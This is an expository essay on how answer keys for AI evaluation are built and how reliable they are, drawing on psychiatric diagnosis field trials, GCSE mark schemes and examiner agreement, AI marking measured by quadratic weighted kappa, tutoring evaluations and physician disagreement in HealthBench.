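A diagnostic manual alone does not determine the answer key, because someone still has to apply its criteria to each patient. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) measured how consistently clinicians do this. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, without knowing the patient's previous diagnoses. Each clinician then recorded a diagnosis with the help of a computerised checklist.

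Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.67 for PTSD but only 0.28 for major depression, 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder and about zero for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression.

Kappa is easier to interpret as the chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis. If both make the diagnosis in a share *p* of patients, that chance is

*p* + κ(1 − *p*)

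| Diagnosis | Kappa | Approximate share of patients diagnosed | Chance that a second clinician confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 | 44% | 82% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 25% | 60% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 30% | 50% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 20% | 36% |

The third column averages the sites where the trials tested each diagnosis, so the last column is approximate too. The result for depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, is still poor. When one clinician diagnosed depression, a second was about as likely to reject the diagnosis as to confirm it.

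The two clinicians agreed on about 70% of patients, including those both considered free of depression. If every patient either meets the criteria or does not, one clinician must be wrong in each disagreement, so their average accuracy can be at most about 85%. A model that applied the criteria perfectly would therefore score at most about 85%, on average, against a single clinician's labels.

Some of the disagreement may come from the patients, who can describe themselves differently on different days. An accompanying editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, notes that the clinicians had little information beyond a single interview. It attributes the low figure for depression partly to the criteria themselves, which cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. An answer key based on repeated interviews and medical records might be considerably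 better.

How well clinicians agree can depend as much on the hospital as on the diagnosis. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at a centre in San Antonio. An evaluator who takes labels from patient records should therefore measure agreement at the hospital that supplied the records instead of relying on a published average.

### Language models on psychiatric cases

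Written cases avoid some of these problems because every reader gets the same information. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) used 106 cases from a teaching book for DSM-5-TR. The prompt named the manual, and the answer key was the diagnoses that the case authors intended.

Four OpenAI and Google models from 2025 found 73–82% of the intended diagnoses, and 53–78% of the diagnoses they gave were in the answer key. The models tended to overdiagnose. Every model gave at least one diagnosis for a case with no disorder.

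The researchers then asked each model to compare its diagnoses in pairs and remove any that another diagnosis explained better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash removed 54 diagnoses that were not in the key and only 3 that were. OpenAI's o3-pro removed 8 that were not in the key and 9 that were.

An extra diagnosis may also be defensible. The case authors wrote their cases to illustrate particular disorders, and a second psychiatrist using the same manual might have added another diagnosis. Because the study has only one set of intended answers, its scores cannot separate a model's mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion. Scores could also differ under ICD-11, particularly on trauma cases like Marta's.

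This research often uses the American manual, the DSM. Wang and Jiang (2026) built the database behind CapyEngine, a diagnostic tool for mental health professionals, from DSM-5-TR. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, including several with DSM-5 or DSM-5-TR cases. The studies' reference standards varied widely, so averaging their accuracy figures would combine measures of different things.

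A benchmark can also score symptoms instead of the diagnosis. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* used the AMDP system, a list of 100 symptoms and other findings that belongs to neither manual. Ten models read transcripts of three simulated interviews, while 108 early-career clinicians watched the recordings. The best two models were right on 72% of items, as judged against an expert panel, and outperformed about 64% of the clinicians.

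A key like this would still work if the diagnostic manual changed. If a model correctly records that Marta has intrusive memories, avoids cars and isn't on guard, software can apply either set of criteria to those findings. The evaluator can then tell whether a wrong diagnosis came from misreading the patient or from using different rules. The method still depends on the panel, and even the best models scored only 60% on the interview about schizophrenia.

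### Methods for cases without a perfect test

Medical statisticians have several ways to evaluate a test when no method can establish the truth with certainty. One is a composite reference standard, which combines imperfect tests by a fixed rule. Suppose two tests each detect 80% of cases and clear 95% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If a patient counts as ill when *either* test is positive, the composite detects 96% of cases and clears about 90% of healthy people. If *both* must be positive, it detects only 64% of cases but clears 99.75% of healthy people.

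The rule therefore determines how many patients count as ill. In the German study, a key that accepted either definition of PTSD would contain 152 cases, and one that required both would contain 74. Evaluators should settle on the rule before they see the model's answers. They should also leave those answers out of the composite, because otherwise the model would be graded partly against its own output.

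Latent class analysis treats the truth as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Let π be the share of people who have the condition. Each test *i* detects a share *sᵢ* of the people who have the condition and clears a share *cᵢ* of those who don't. The chance that three tests are all positive is then

π*s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − π)(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃)

The other seven patterns of results have similar equations. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so only seven are independent. That is exactly enough for the researcher to estimate the seven unknowns without having to say which patients are really ill.

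Multiplying the chances is valid only if the tests' errors are independent among people with the same true status. Suppose that half of the patients have a condition, and that three clinicians all misdiagnose the same 10% of patients, half of them ill and half healthy. On everyone else, each clinician is independently right 90% of the time, so each one's true accuracy is 81%. Any two clinicians will agree on 83.8% of patients. Latent class analysis will fit the data perfectly but estimate each clinician's accuracy at 91%, because it counts the shared mistakes as evidence that the clinicians are right.

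The three sets of verdicts would not reveal the error. With more tests, statisticians can model some of the dependence, but they then need further assumptions about which tests share mistakes. Psychiatric assessments are likely to share many mistakes, since they usually rely on the same patient's account. An evaluator who used several language models as the tests would have the same problem if the models were trained on similar texts.

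The psychiatrist Allen Frances argues that complex PTSD is just a severe form of PTSD. In response, the chapter on ICD-11 cites two studies that found distinct groups of patients rather than a single scale of severity. These findings support describing the groups separately, but they do not show that Marta, who fits neither ICD-11 category, should have no PTSD diagnosis.

The most modest approach is to report agreement instead of accuracy. A model that applied DSM-5 perfectly to the German sample would have 65% positive agreement and 98% negative agreement with ICD-11. These are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but their names do not imply that ICD-11 is the truth. The two figures also show the disagreement over positive cases, which is not visible in the overall score of 96.8%.

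### What developers have to disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if developers report them. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum reporting requirements for published studies of diagnostic AI. It extends the 2015 STARD checklist. Under that checklist, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain why they chose it over any alternatives. They should also state the cut-offs they used and whether the people who applied the standard knew the result of the test under study.

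The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, addresses similar questions in a non-binding draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. For both training and test data, the agency asks developers for information on the reference standard and how people labelled the data, as Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* explains. Where the standard rests on clinicians' judgements, it also asks how developers collected and reconciled those judgements and how much they varied between clinicians.

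Under these requirements, readers would learn that a PTSD tool used DSM-5-TR, but they would learn how it performs under ICD-11 only if the developer had tested that too. When a condition has competing definitions, producing a second set of scores would often take little extra work, because the same patient information can be classified under both. The second set would be especially useful to a hospital that uses the other manual.

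### Scoring an answer that gives both sides

Some systems show users the conflict. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes one for ME/CFS, also called chronic fatigue syndrome. Six sets of diagnostic criteria for the condition, dating from 1991 to 2021, are in use. Treatment guidelines also conflict. For example, NICE advises against graded exercise therapy, while a German institute, reading the same trial differently, has reported some short-term benefits from behavioural therapy.

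ARCagent searches 1,706 passages from ten sources and has a hand-written register of four disputes, including the one over diagnostic criteria. When a question matches a phrase listed for one of these disputes, the software compares the positions taken in the passages it has found. If they differ, it instructs the language model to present both and name their sources. On other questions it ranks passages about the disputes lower, so it could miss a conflict if the register doesn't include it or the question is worded unexpectedly.

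Chen tested ARCagent on 1,200 questions with hand-written key points. An automated grader checked each answer three times and gave credit for a point if at least two checks found it. ARCagent scored 95.3%, compared with 91.1% for Grok 4.20, the model it is built on. On questions about conflicting guidelines, the scores were 92.5% and 87.6%.

Three medical graduate students rated 50 question-and-answer pairs, and their ratings did not confirm ARCagent's overall lead. ARCagent scored 93.6% and Grok alone scored 94.1%. The students judged qualities such as accuracy and usefulness instead of counting key points, so they may have valued the extra viewpoints less than the grader did. The sample is too small to show that Grok's answers were better.

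One of Chen's examples shows how difficult these answers are to mark. The question is whether a patient meets the criteria if she has had severe fatigue, unrefreshing sleep and worse symptoms after exertion for five months, but no cognitive impairment. The expected answer is that she falls short of the six months required by the US Institute of Medicine's 2015 criteria, and that those criteria require cognitive impairment while a Canadian definition from 2003 does not. But the 2015 criteria accept either cognitive impairment or orthostatic intolerance (symptoms that get worse on standing), so a model that described them correctly could lose a point.

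NICE's 2021 guideline allows a diagnosis after three months but requires cognitive difficulties. The patient therefore meets neither the American nor the British criteria, for different reasons. An answer that compares the two should make clear that they lead to the same conclusion. A month later, if she also felt dizzy whenever she stood up, she could meet the American criteria but still not the British ones.

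Such an answer is best scored in parts. For each set of criteria, a rubric can give one point for stating the rule correctly and another for applying it correctly to the patient. It can add a point for telling her which criteria doctors use where she lives. Simply mentioning that experts disagree should earn nothing, since a model could add that sentence to every answer.

The rubric should also deduct points for inventing a conflict. In the German study, "it depends on the manual" would have been wrong for 97% of people, though right for about half of those who met at least one definition. Chen's tests include some questions on which the sources agree, such as how patients should pace their activity, and the expected answers to those questions mention no dispute.

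## Curricula and mark schemes as the answer key

School exams are a convenient source of questions for testing AI because exam boards publish both the papers and the mark schemes. But examiners use mark schemes to decide whether a 16-year-old has learned what a course requires, and that can differ from what a scientist would say. An AI system marked the same way can lose marks for giving a more advanced answer.

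### From curriculum to benchmark question

In England the process starts with a specification, an exam board's list of what pupils must learn for a qualification. *4.1 Atomic structure and the periodic table* is part of the exam board AQA's current chemistry specification for GCSEs, the national exams that pupils take at about 16. AQA gives each topic a number, such as 4.1.1.7 for the arrangement of electrons in atoms. Its examiners write questions on these topics, and the mark scheme lists the topic each question tests.

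AQA's *GCSE Chemistry 8462/1F Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2023) explains how the board produces an answer key. A lead writer drafts it and a panel of subject teachers reviews it. Examiners then look at pupils' scripts and agree how to treat answers that the draft did not cover. Anyone who later finds a new kind of answer must refer it to the lead examiner. The examiners therefore finish the key only after seeing pupils' answers, whereas most benchmark builders finish theirs before any model has answered.

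The marking rules are also more detailed than a list of correct answers. "Allow" introduces an acceptable alternative. "Ignore" means a remark does not affect the mark. "Do not accept" means a remark loses the pupil the mark even if they also give the right answer. When a question asks for a fixed number of answers, each extra wrong answer cancels a right one. A pupil who is asked to name two magnetic materials and writes "iron, steel, tin" gets one mark out of two.

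Much of a mark scheme's detail can be lost when a researcher turns an exam question into a benchmark item. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, give the example of finding the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The mark scheme gives one mark for a correct method, such as breaking either number into its prime factors, and one for the answer, 42. A benchmark that keeps only "42" gives no credit to a model that factorises correctly but gets the answer wrong, though a pupil would get half marks. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which simulates school exams, preserves more of the original marking by scoring the working and the efficiency of the reasoning as well as the answer.

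AI researchers have tested models on exams from many countries. GAOKAO-Bench (2023) uses China's university entrance exam, and M3Exam (2023) has official exam questions in nine languages. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included scores on American Advanced Placement exams. E-Eval, one of the tests in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), has multiple-choice questions covering Chinese schooling from primary to high school.

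Other researchers start from the curriculum instead of past papers. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) follows the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American states have adopted. These standards describe what pupils should be able to do, combining scientific ideas with practices such as planning an investigation. Unlike past papers, they don't come with questions and answers, so someone has to write both, but new questions are less likely to be in a model's training data.

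### Eight electrons or eighteen

Electrons in an atom occupy shells around the nucleus. Shell number *n* can hold 2*n*² electrons, so the first four shells can hold 2, 8, 18 and 32. But many pupils in England learn that the third shell holds 8. The revision guide *Electronic Structure (AQA GCSE Chemistry)* calls this a simplified model for GCSE. *Electron configuration*, a school worksheet for pupils who have finished the course, says that the third shell can hold 18 and that the earlier teaching was not a lie.

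AQA's specification does not contain the simplified claim. It requires pupils to know the electron arrangements of the first 20 elements, and it says that the noble gases other than helium have eight outer electrons. Both are consistent with the science. Argon, element 18, has the arrangement 2,8,8. The next electron goes into the fourth shell because the remaining places in the third have higher energy, so potassium is 2,8,8,1 and calcium is 2,8,8,2. The third shell starts to fill again at scandium (2,8,9,2), which is element 21 and so just outside the range pupils must know.

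The mark schemes are less consistent. AQA's *GCSE Chemistry 8462/1F Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2022) accepts "complete outer shell" for the ions that magnesium and oxygen form, which is correct because both ions have the arrangement 2,8 and the second shell is full at 8. But a scheme from another board, OCR, reproduced on the revision site Physics & Maths Tutor, credits argon with a "full outer shell", and a set of past mark schemes from Chipping Sodbury School credits neon and argon with "complete outer energy levels". Neon's outer shell is full, but argon's has room for ten more electrons.

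In *third electron shell is filled by 8 electrons*, Keith Taber, an emeritus professor of science education at Cambridge, treats the title's claim as a misconception. He argues in *atoms with eight electrons have full outer shells* that compounds such as phosphorus pentachloride could not exist if eight were the limit in the third shell. He also cites nitrates, but nitrogen's outer electrons are in the second shell, so nitrates are not evidence about the third. An evaluator who copies an expert's correction into a key should check it as carefully as the textbook.

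Suppose an evaluator asks an AI system, "How many electrons can the third shell hold?" The specification doesn't include the answer, so a "curriculum" key would come from revision guides or from what teachers usually say. An answer earns one usefulness point in the table if a pupil could use it to write potassium's electron arrangement correctly, and another if she would not have to unlearn it later.

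| Answer | As commonly taught at GCSE | By science | Usefulness to the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | Right | Wrong | 1 of 2 |
| "18" | Wrong | Right | 1 of 2 |
| "8 at this level, 18 in full" | Right, if the grader accepts the addition | Right, if the grader accepts the addition | 2 of 2 |

A pupil who knows only that the third shell holds 18 electrons could easily write 2,8,9 for potassium and lose the mark. The third answer avoids this, but a grader that mechanically applied the rule about extra answers could count one of its two numbers as an error and give it no marks. A better answer would be that the third shell can hold 18 electrons but never has more than 8 in the first 20 elements, which is true and gives the pupil what she needs for the exam.

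AQA's rules provide for scientifically correct answers that go beyond the specification, so a human examiner might well accept "18". But advanced answers do not always get credit. In a 2023 question about iron oxide reacting with carbon, the expected answer is that the iron oxide loses oxygen, and AQA tells examiners to ignore references to gaining electrons. A model that mentioned only electrons would get no marks, even though chemists define reduction more generally as a gain of electrons.

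### Simplified content and conflicting content

Stating the pupil's level usually settles a conflict over simplification, but some curricula disagree about the content itself. Since 2017, Japan's curriculum guidelines for younger pupils have described the Takeshima islands as an inherent part of Japanese territory. South Korean schools teach that the same islands, which Koreans call Dokdo, belong to South Korea. A 17-year-old in either country would learn a longer version of their country's claim, so stating the school year doesn't resolve the conflict.

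Texas's curriculum and most historians long differed on how much emphasis to give slavery as a cause of the Civil War. The curriculum used to list sectionalism, states' rights and slavery as causes. In 2018 the state's board of education voted to give the expansion of slavery the central role. Most historians had held that view for decades, and no recent discovery prompted the change. A benchmark built from the older standard would have penalised a model for stating the historians' view firmly.

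Disagreements over biology curricula often concern what to leave out. In 2017 Turkey's education authorities announced they would remove evolution from secondary school biology, and an official explained that pupils lacked the background to understand it. India's national textbook body later dropped the topic from its science book for 15- and 16-year-olds but kept it in biology for older pupils. England teaches it to ten-year-olds. When a curriculum omits evolution, the evaluator can take the reference answer from the scientific consensus, because the omission does not make "species do not evolve" correct. The law that Tennessee had from 1925 to 1967 did conflict with that consensus, because it banned teaching that humans descended from other animals.

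The nearest AI evaluation to these cases is probably BorderLines, which Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch published in 2024. It asked language models who owns 251 disputed territories, using the languages of the countries that claim them, and the answers often changed with the language. BorderLines measures consistency rather than agreement with a curriculum. A tutor that told Korean pupils the islands were Korean and Japanese pupils they were Japanese would match both national curricula but be inconsistent. An answer that described both claims and explained that South Korea controls the islands would be consistent and accurate, but an examiner in either country might not give it full marks.

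### Marks that senior examiners set

A mark scheme for essays cannot list every acceptable answer, so the standard depends on how examiners apply it. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018), a report for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes how exam boards check this. Senior examiners choose some pupils' answers and give each a "definitive" mark. The board mixes these answers, unidentified, into the ones an examiner receives, typically at a rate of about 5%. If the examiner's marks differ too much from the definitive ones, the board may retrain the examiner or stop them from marking.

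Some boards also have two examiners mark a sample of longer answers independently. If the examiners give 14 and 16 out of 20, one board awards the higher mark if the gap is within an agreed limit. Another always has a senior examiner as the second marker and awards that person's mark, which might be the 14. The same answer can therefore get a different mark depending on how the board settles disagreements.

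Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017 to estimate a pupil's chance of receiving the grade that the definitive marks would give. The highest estimate for a single qualification was 0.96, in mathematics, and the lowest was 0.52, in English language and literature. Neither figure is a subject average, and only three of the 86 qualifications with complete data were in English language and literature.

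Dennis Sherwood, who has campaigned for more reliable grades, compares a 0.50 chance of receiving the definitive grade to a coin toss. The probability is the same, but picking at random from all the available grades would match the definitive grade much less often. For every qualification, the chance of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95. Sherwood also points out that Ofqual has published these subject figures only once, so they may no longer describe current marking.

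The figures depend on the grade boundaries as well as on the examiners. Suppose examiners' total marks scatter around the definitive total with a standard deviation of σ, with no overall bias, and that each grade is *w* marks wide. If pupils are spread evenly across a grade and σ is well below *w*,

chance of the definitive grade ≈ 1 − 0.8σ/*w*

With σ = 3 and grades 10 marks wide, pupils have on average a 76% chance of receiving the definitive grade. The same marking would give 88% if the grades were 20 marks wide. With the narrower grades, the chance ranges from about 50% for a pupil on a boundary to 90% for one in the middle of a grade.

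Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards' systems record only one, the definitive mark. The chance of receiving *a* legitimate grade would therefore be somewhat higher than their figures. They also acknowledge that the definitive mark might be wrong when most examiners give a different one. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual, recommends the word "agreement" instead of "accuracy" for comparisons with a senior examiner's mark on subjective questions.

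### Judging an AI marker against examiners

Researchers most often measure this agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it penalises a large gap between two marks much more than a small one. The formula in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) simplifies to

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two markers' marks) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

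The chance figure comes from comparing every mark one marker gave with every mark the other gave. A QWK of 1 means the two markers' marks are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance.

A high QWK can hide a consistent bias. Suppose an examiner gives five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 marks, and an AI marker gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average squared gap between their marks is 1 and the average expected by chance is 5, so QWK is 0.8, which many researchers would call close agreement. But the AI marked every essay one mark lower than the examiner did, and an exam board that used it might lower some pupils' grades. The correlation between their marks is 1, so it doesn't reflect the bias at all. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) therefore treats QWK as its main measure and warns that correlation can be high when agreement is low.

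QWK can also mislead when most answers get similar marks. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) adds the share of scores within one point of each other for this reason. That measure is uninformative on a question worth one mark, because every possible pair of marks is within one point.

Fox and colleagues applied QWK to 32,534 answers from GCSE mock exams, each marked independently by two examiners. The models received the question, the mark scheme and the pupil's answer, including images of handwriting, and returned a single number. The researchers calculated QWK separately for each question, then averaged the results so that questions worth more marks counted for more.

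The table compares their results with an estimate for an ideal marker, which always gives the average of the marks that all examiners would give. If each examiner's mark is that average plus an independent personal error, and two examiners agree at a QWK of *r*, the ideal marker would agree with each of them at a QWK of 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

| Subject | The two examiners with each other | Best model with each examiner | Ideal marker with each examiner (estimate) |
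|---|---|---|---|
| English language | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

In all three, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. This is good evidence that AI can mark these papers consistently, but it does not show that the model judges quality better than an examiner, because a marker can get the same result just by marking more consistently.

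The models' lead over the examiners is clearer in English and science than in mathematics, where the confidence interval for the difference starts at zero. The English result comes from only 899 answers to eight questions. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which favours the models slightly. They work for Medly AI and used its mock exams, whose questions resemble official ones. Some models marked essays noticeably more harshly than the examiners did, especially Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B.

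An evaluator with only one examiner's marks would not know how to interpret such scores. A QWK of 0.70 would be higher than a second examiner achieved in English but much lower than one achieved in mathematics. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) has this problem because its reference standard is one tutor's marks on 47 questions. It tests a system in which GPT-5 writes marking criteria from the curriculum and then applies them. The paper reports that the tutor's marks contain a few errors because the tutor was short of time. When the system and the tutor disagree, the marks alone cannot show which is wrong.

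Using several examiners is better, but the comparison has to be fair. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) first measures how consistently three people mark, calls this the "reliability ceiling", and then compares each model with their consensus. Agreement between examiners is not really a ceiling, as the GCSE results show. A consensus is also easier to agree with than a single examiner, because some of the individual errors cancel out. If examiners agree with one another at 0.65, a fourth examiner, no better than the others, would agree with the average of three at about 0.74. An AI marker of the same quality would therefore seem to beat the human examiners by 0.09. Fox and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model with each examiner separately.

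Even perfect agreement with human markers would not show how a model arrived at its marks. Williamson sets out four possible claims for an automated marker: that it predicts human marks, complements them, replicates human marking with its flaws, or improves on it. Agreement alone supports only the first claim. For example, a system might predict marks well from the length of an answer, and pupils who found out could gain marks by padding their essays. To support a stronger claim, evaluators would need to check whether equally good answers in different styles get the same mark, and whether errors affect some groups of pupils more than others.

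In January 2026 Williamson confirmed that using AI as the sole marker would break Ofqual's rules. That month the regulator's head told MPs that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A-levels, as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports. The GCSE study, published five months later, weakens the case that AI marks too inconsistently. But the rule also rests on a requirement for human judgement, and a high agreement score would not meet that requirement. Ofqual does support research on using AI to check examiners' marks. Such checks could be useful in subjects where examiners often disagree.

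### What counts as good tutoring

Tutoring is harder to score than marking, because a tutor can give the right answer and still teach badly. *OmniEdu* (2026) groups educational tests by whether they measure a model's ability to do school work, its understanding of how the curriculum is organised, or its ability to teach. Benchmarks built from exams mostly measure the ability to do school work. A tutor that immediately told a pupil that the highest common factor is 42 would do well on such a test, but the pupil might learn nothing about finding factors.

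*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on questions from Chilean exams for teachers' professional development. The 97 models scored between 28% and 89%. The test costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it when a new model comes out. However, a model that picks "ask the pupil to explain her reasoning" from a list of options may still give a pupil the answer in a real conversation. The answer key also reflects what one country's examiners consider good teaching.

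Google's researchers used teachers' judgements instead in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). In the study, 189 educators acted as pupils and talked with pairs of AI models without knowing which was which. Then 206 experts judged which model had better supported the pupil's learning. Excluding ties, they preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its comparisons with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These models are now well out of date. Google was also testing its own product, though the blind comparisons reduce the risk of bias.

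These experts could notice things an exam key would miss, such as a tutor giving away the answer too soon. But a preference between two conversations shows only which one was better, and both could have been poor. Adults who play pupils may also find an explanation clear when a real 13-year-old would not understand it. Only trials that measure learning gains can show whether pupils learn more.

Teachers' ratings could differ between countries, as exam keys do. A teacher who values discovery might prefer a tutor that withholds the answer for several turns, while one preparing a class for next week's exam might prefer a direct explanation. An evaluator can reduce such disagreement by telling the raters the pupil's age, course and immediate goal. For a pupil who asks about the third electron shell the night before a GCSE, a good reply might start with potassium's electron arrangement and explain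 in one sentence why the shell can hold 18 electrons.

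## Expert panels as the answer key

Few guidelines cover how to answer a patient who is afraid of needles. An evaluator can ask doctors to write the key for scoring such answers, much as Google asked teachers to judge AI tutors. The best-known example of a key written by doctors is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). That is an average of only 4.4 physicians per country. HealthBench sorts physicians into 26 specialties, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). That makes 1,560 combinations of country and specialty, far more than 262 physicians could cover. The physicians are also not a random sample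 of the world's doctors, so their level of agreement may differ from that of the profession as a whole.

The benchmark has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and the model writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging these replies (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). Each criterion describes something a reply might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar.

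| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

An otherwise good reply that ignores the needles and invents a detail scores 8 out of 22, or 36%. Whoever writes such a rubric decides what to list and how many points each item is worth, and no one could confirm from a guideline that safety monitoring deserves 7 points and the needles 6.

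The automated grader, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against one criterion at a time. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across 3,671 conversations. They describe important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, in areas such as referring emergencies and asking for missing information.

Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, complained that HealthBench scores depend largely on arbitrary or subjective choices of style. The company had just done worse than general-purpose models in a published comparison. The complaint is exaggerated if "style" means communication, given its small share of the criteria, but it has some merit for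 completeness, because doctors can reasonably differ on how much a patient needs to hear.

Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 13% on OpenAI's medical benchmark, while those who could use OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* notes OpenAI's caution that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies. A doctor who writes a short, sensible reply loses points for everything she thought could wait until the appointment.

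### What HealthBench Professional changed

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, in which clinicians rather than patients ask the questions. According to the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, it covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and uses physician-written conversations and several levels of physician scoring. It has 525 cases, each with its own rubric, and adjusts scores for length, which should reduce the advantage of replies that mention everything.

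*InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, tried both the original HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, but dropped the original because it no longer separated models well enough. The paper reports specialty scores for the ten models that did best across the whole collection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the top two places in all six named specialties of HealthBench Professional. The same two models came seventh and ninth on PhysicianBench, which other researchers built to test work with patient records.

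The two tests measure different skills, so this does not prove that OpenAI's key favours OpenAI's models. But a company can train its models on the kinds of criteria its physicians write. A hospital choosing between models would do well to look for results from a panel that none of the developers assembled.

### How often the physicians agree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts, released by OpenAI, in which 186 physicians judged whether replies met the consensus criteria. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

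That implies about 77.5% agreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55% to 75% from OpenAI's analysis. The lower figures probably describe macro-F1, a stricter measure, which they report as 0.57 to 0.73 for pairs of physicians, depending on the theme. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

The difference matters because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. If two physicians each mark 77% as met and disagree on 22.5% of cases, their F1 is 0.85 for "met" but only 0.51 for "not met", for an average of 0.68. In a random sample of 3,000 verdicts, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found almost exactly that average between physicians (0.681) and a slightly higher one between GPT-4.1 and the physicians (0.707). Marking 77% of criteria as met at random would give 0.50.

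The grader therefore predicts a physician's verdict about as well as another physician does, but neither is very accurate. When one physician marks a criterion as not met, a second agrees only about half the time, so the points a model loses are much less certain than the points it gains. Cohen's kappa is about 0.36, well below the 0.51 in the Japanese version, even though the Japanese version had slightly lower raw agreement.

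Agreement also depends on what the panel is judging. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared AI systems with primary-care physicians in simulated consultations. Raters ranked them consistently on history taking and warning signs, but unreliably on clarity of explanation and handling of the patient's concerns. Evaluators most need a panel for these last two qualities, because guidelines seldom cover them.

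### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in verdicts is due to the physician and how much to the criterion. Their model counts each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met):

verdict = average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + everything else

Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. Physicians' leniency has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 points, so a few outliers cannot explain the disputes.

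The 81.8% includes both disagreement about the same case and real differences between replies, such as when one tells the patient to call an ambulance, another does not, and everyone agrees about both. We can roughly separate the two. If two verdicts on the same case differ with probability *d*, the variance within a case is *d*/2, which here is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting leniency, disagreement about the same case makes up about 60% of the total variance. Differences between replies make up the rest of the 81.8%, or about 22% of the total.

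For some of the conversations, physicians had separately tagged whether there was any uncertainty and of what kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). A narrower tag for insufficient context alone had an odds ratio of 1.56. Evaluators could probably prevent some disputes by stating the patient's age, country and medicines, though the researchers did not test this. The gain might be modest, because the three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

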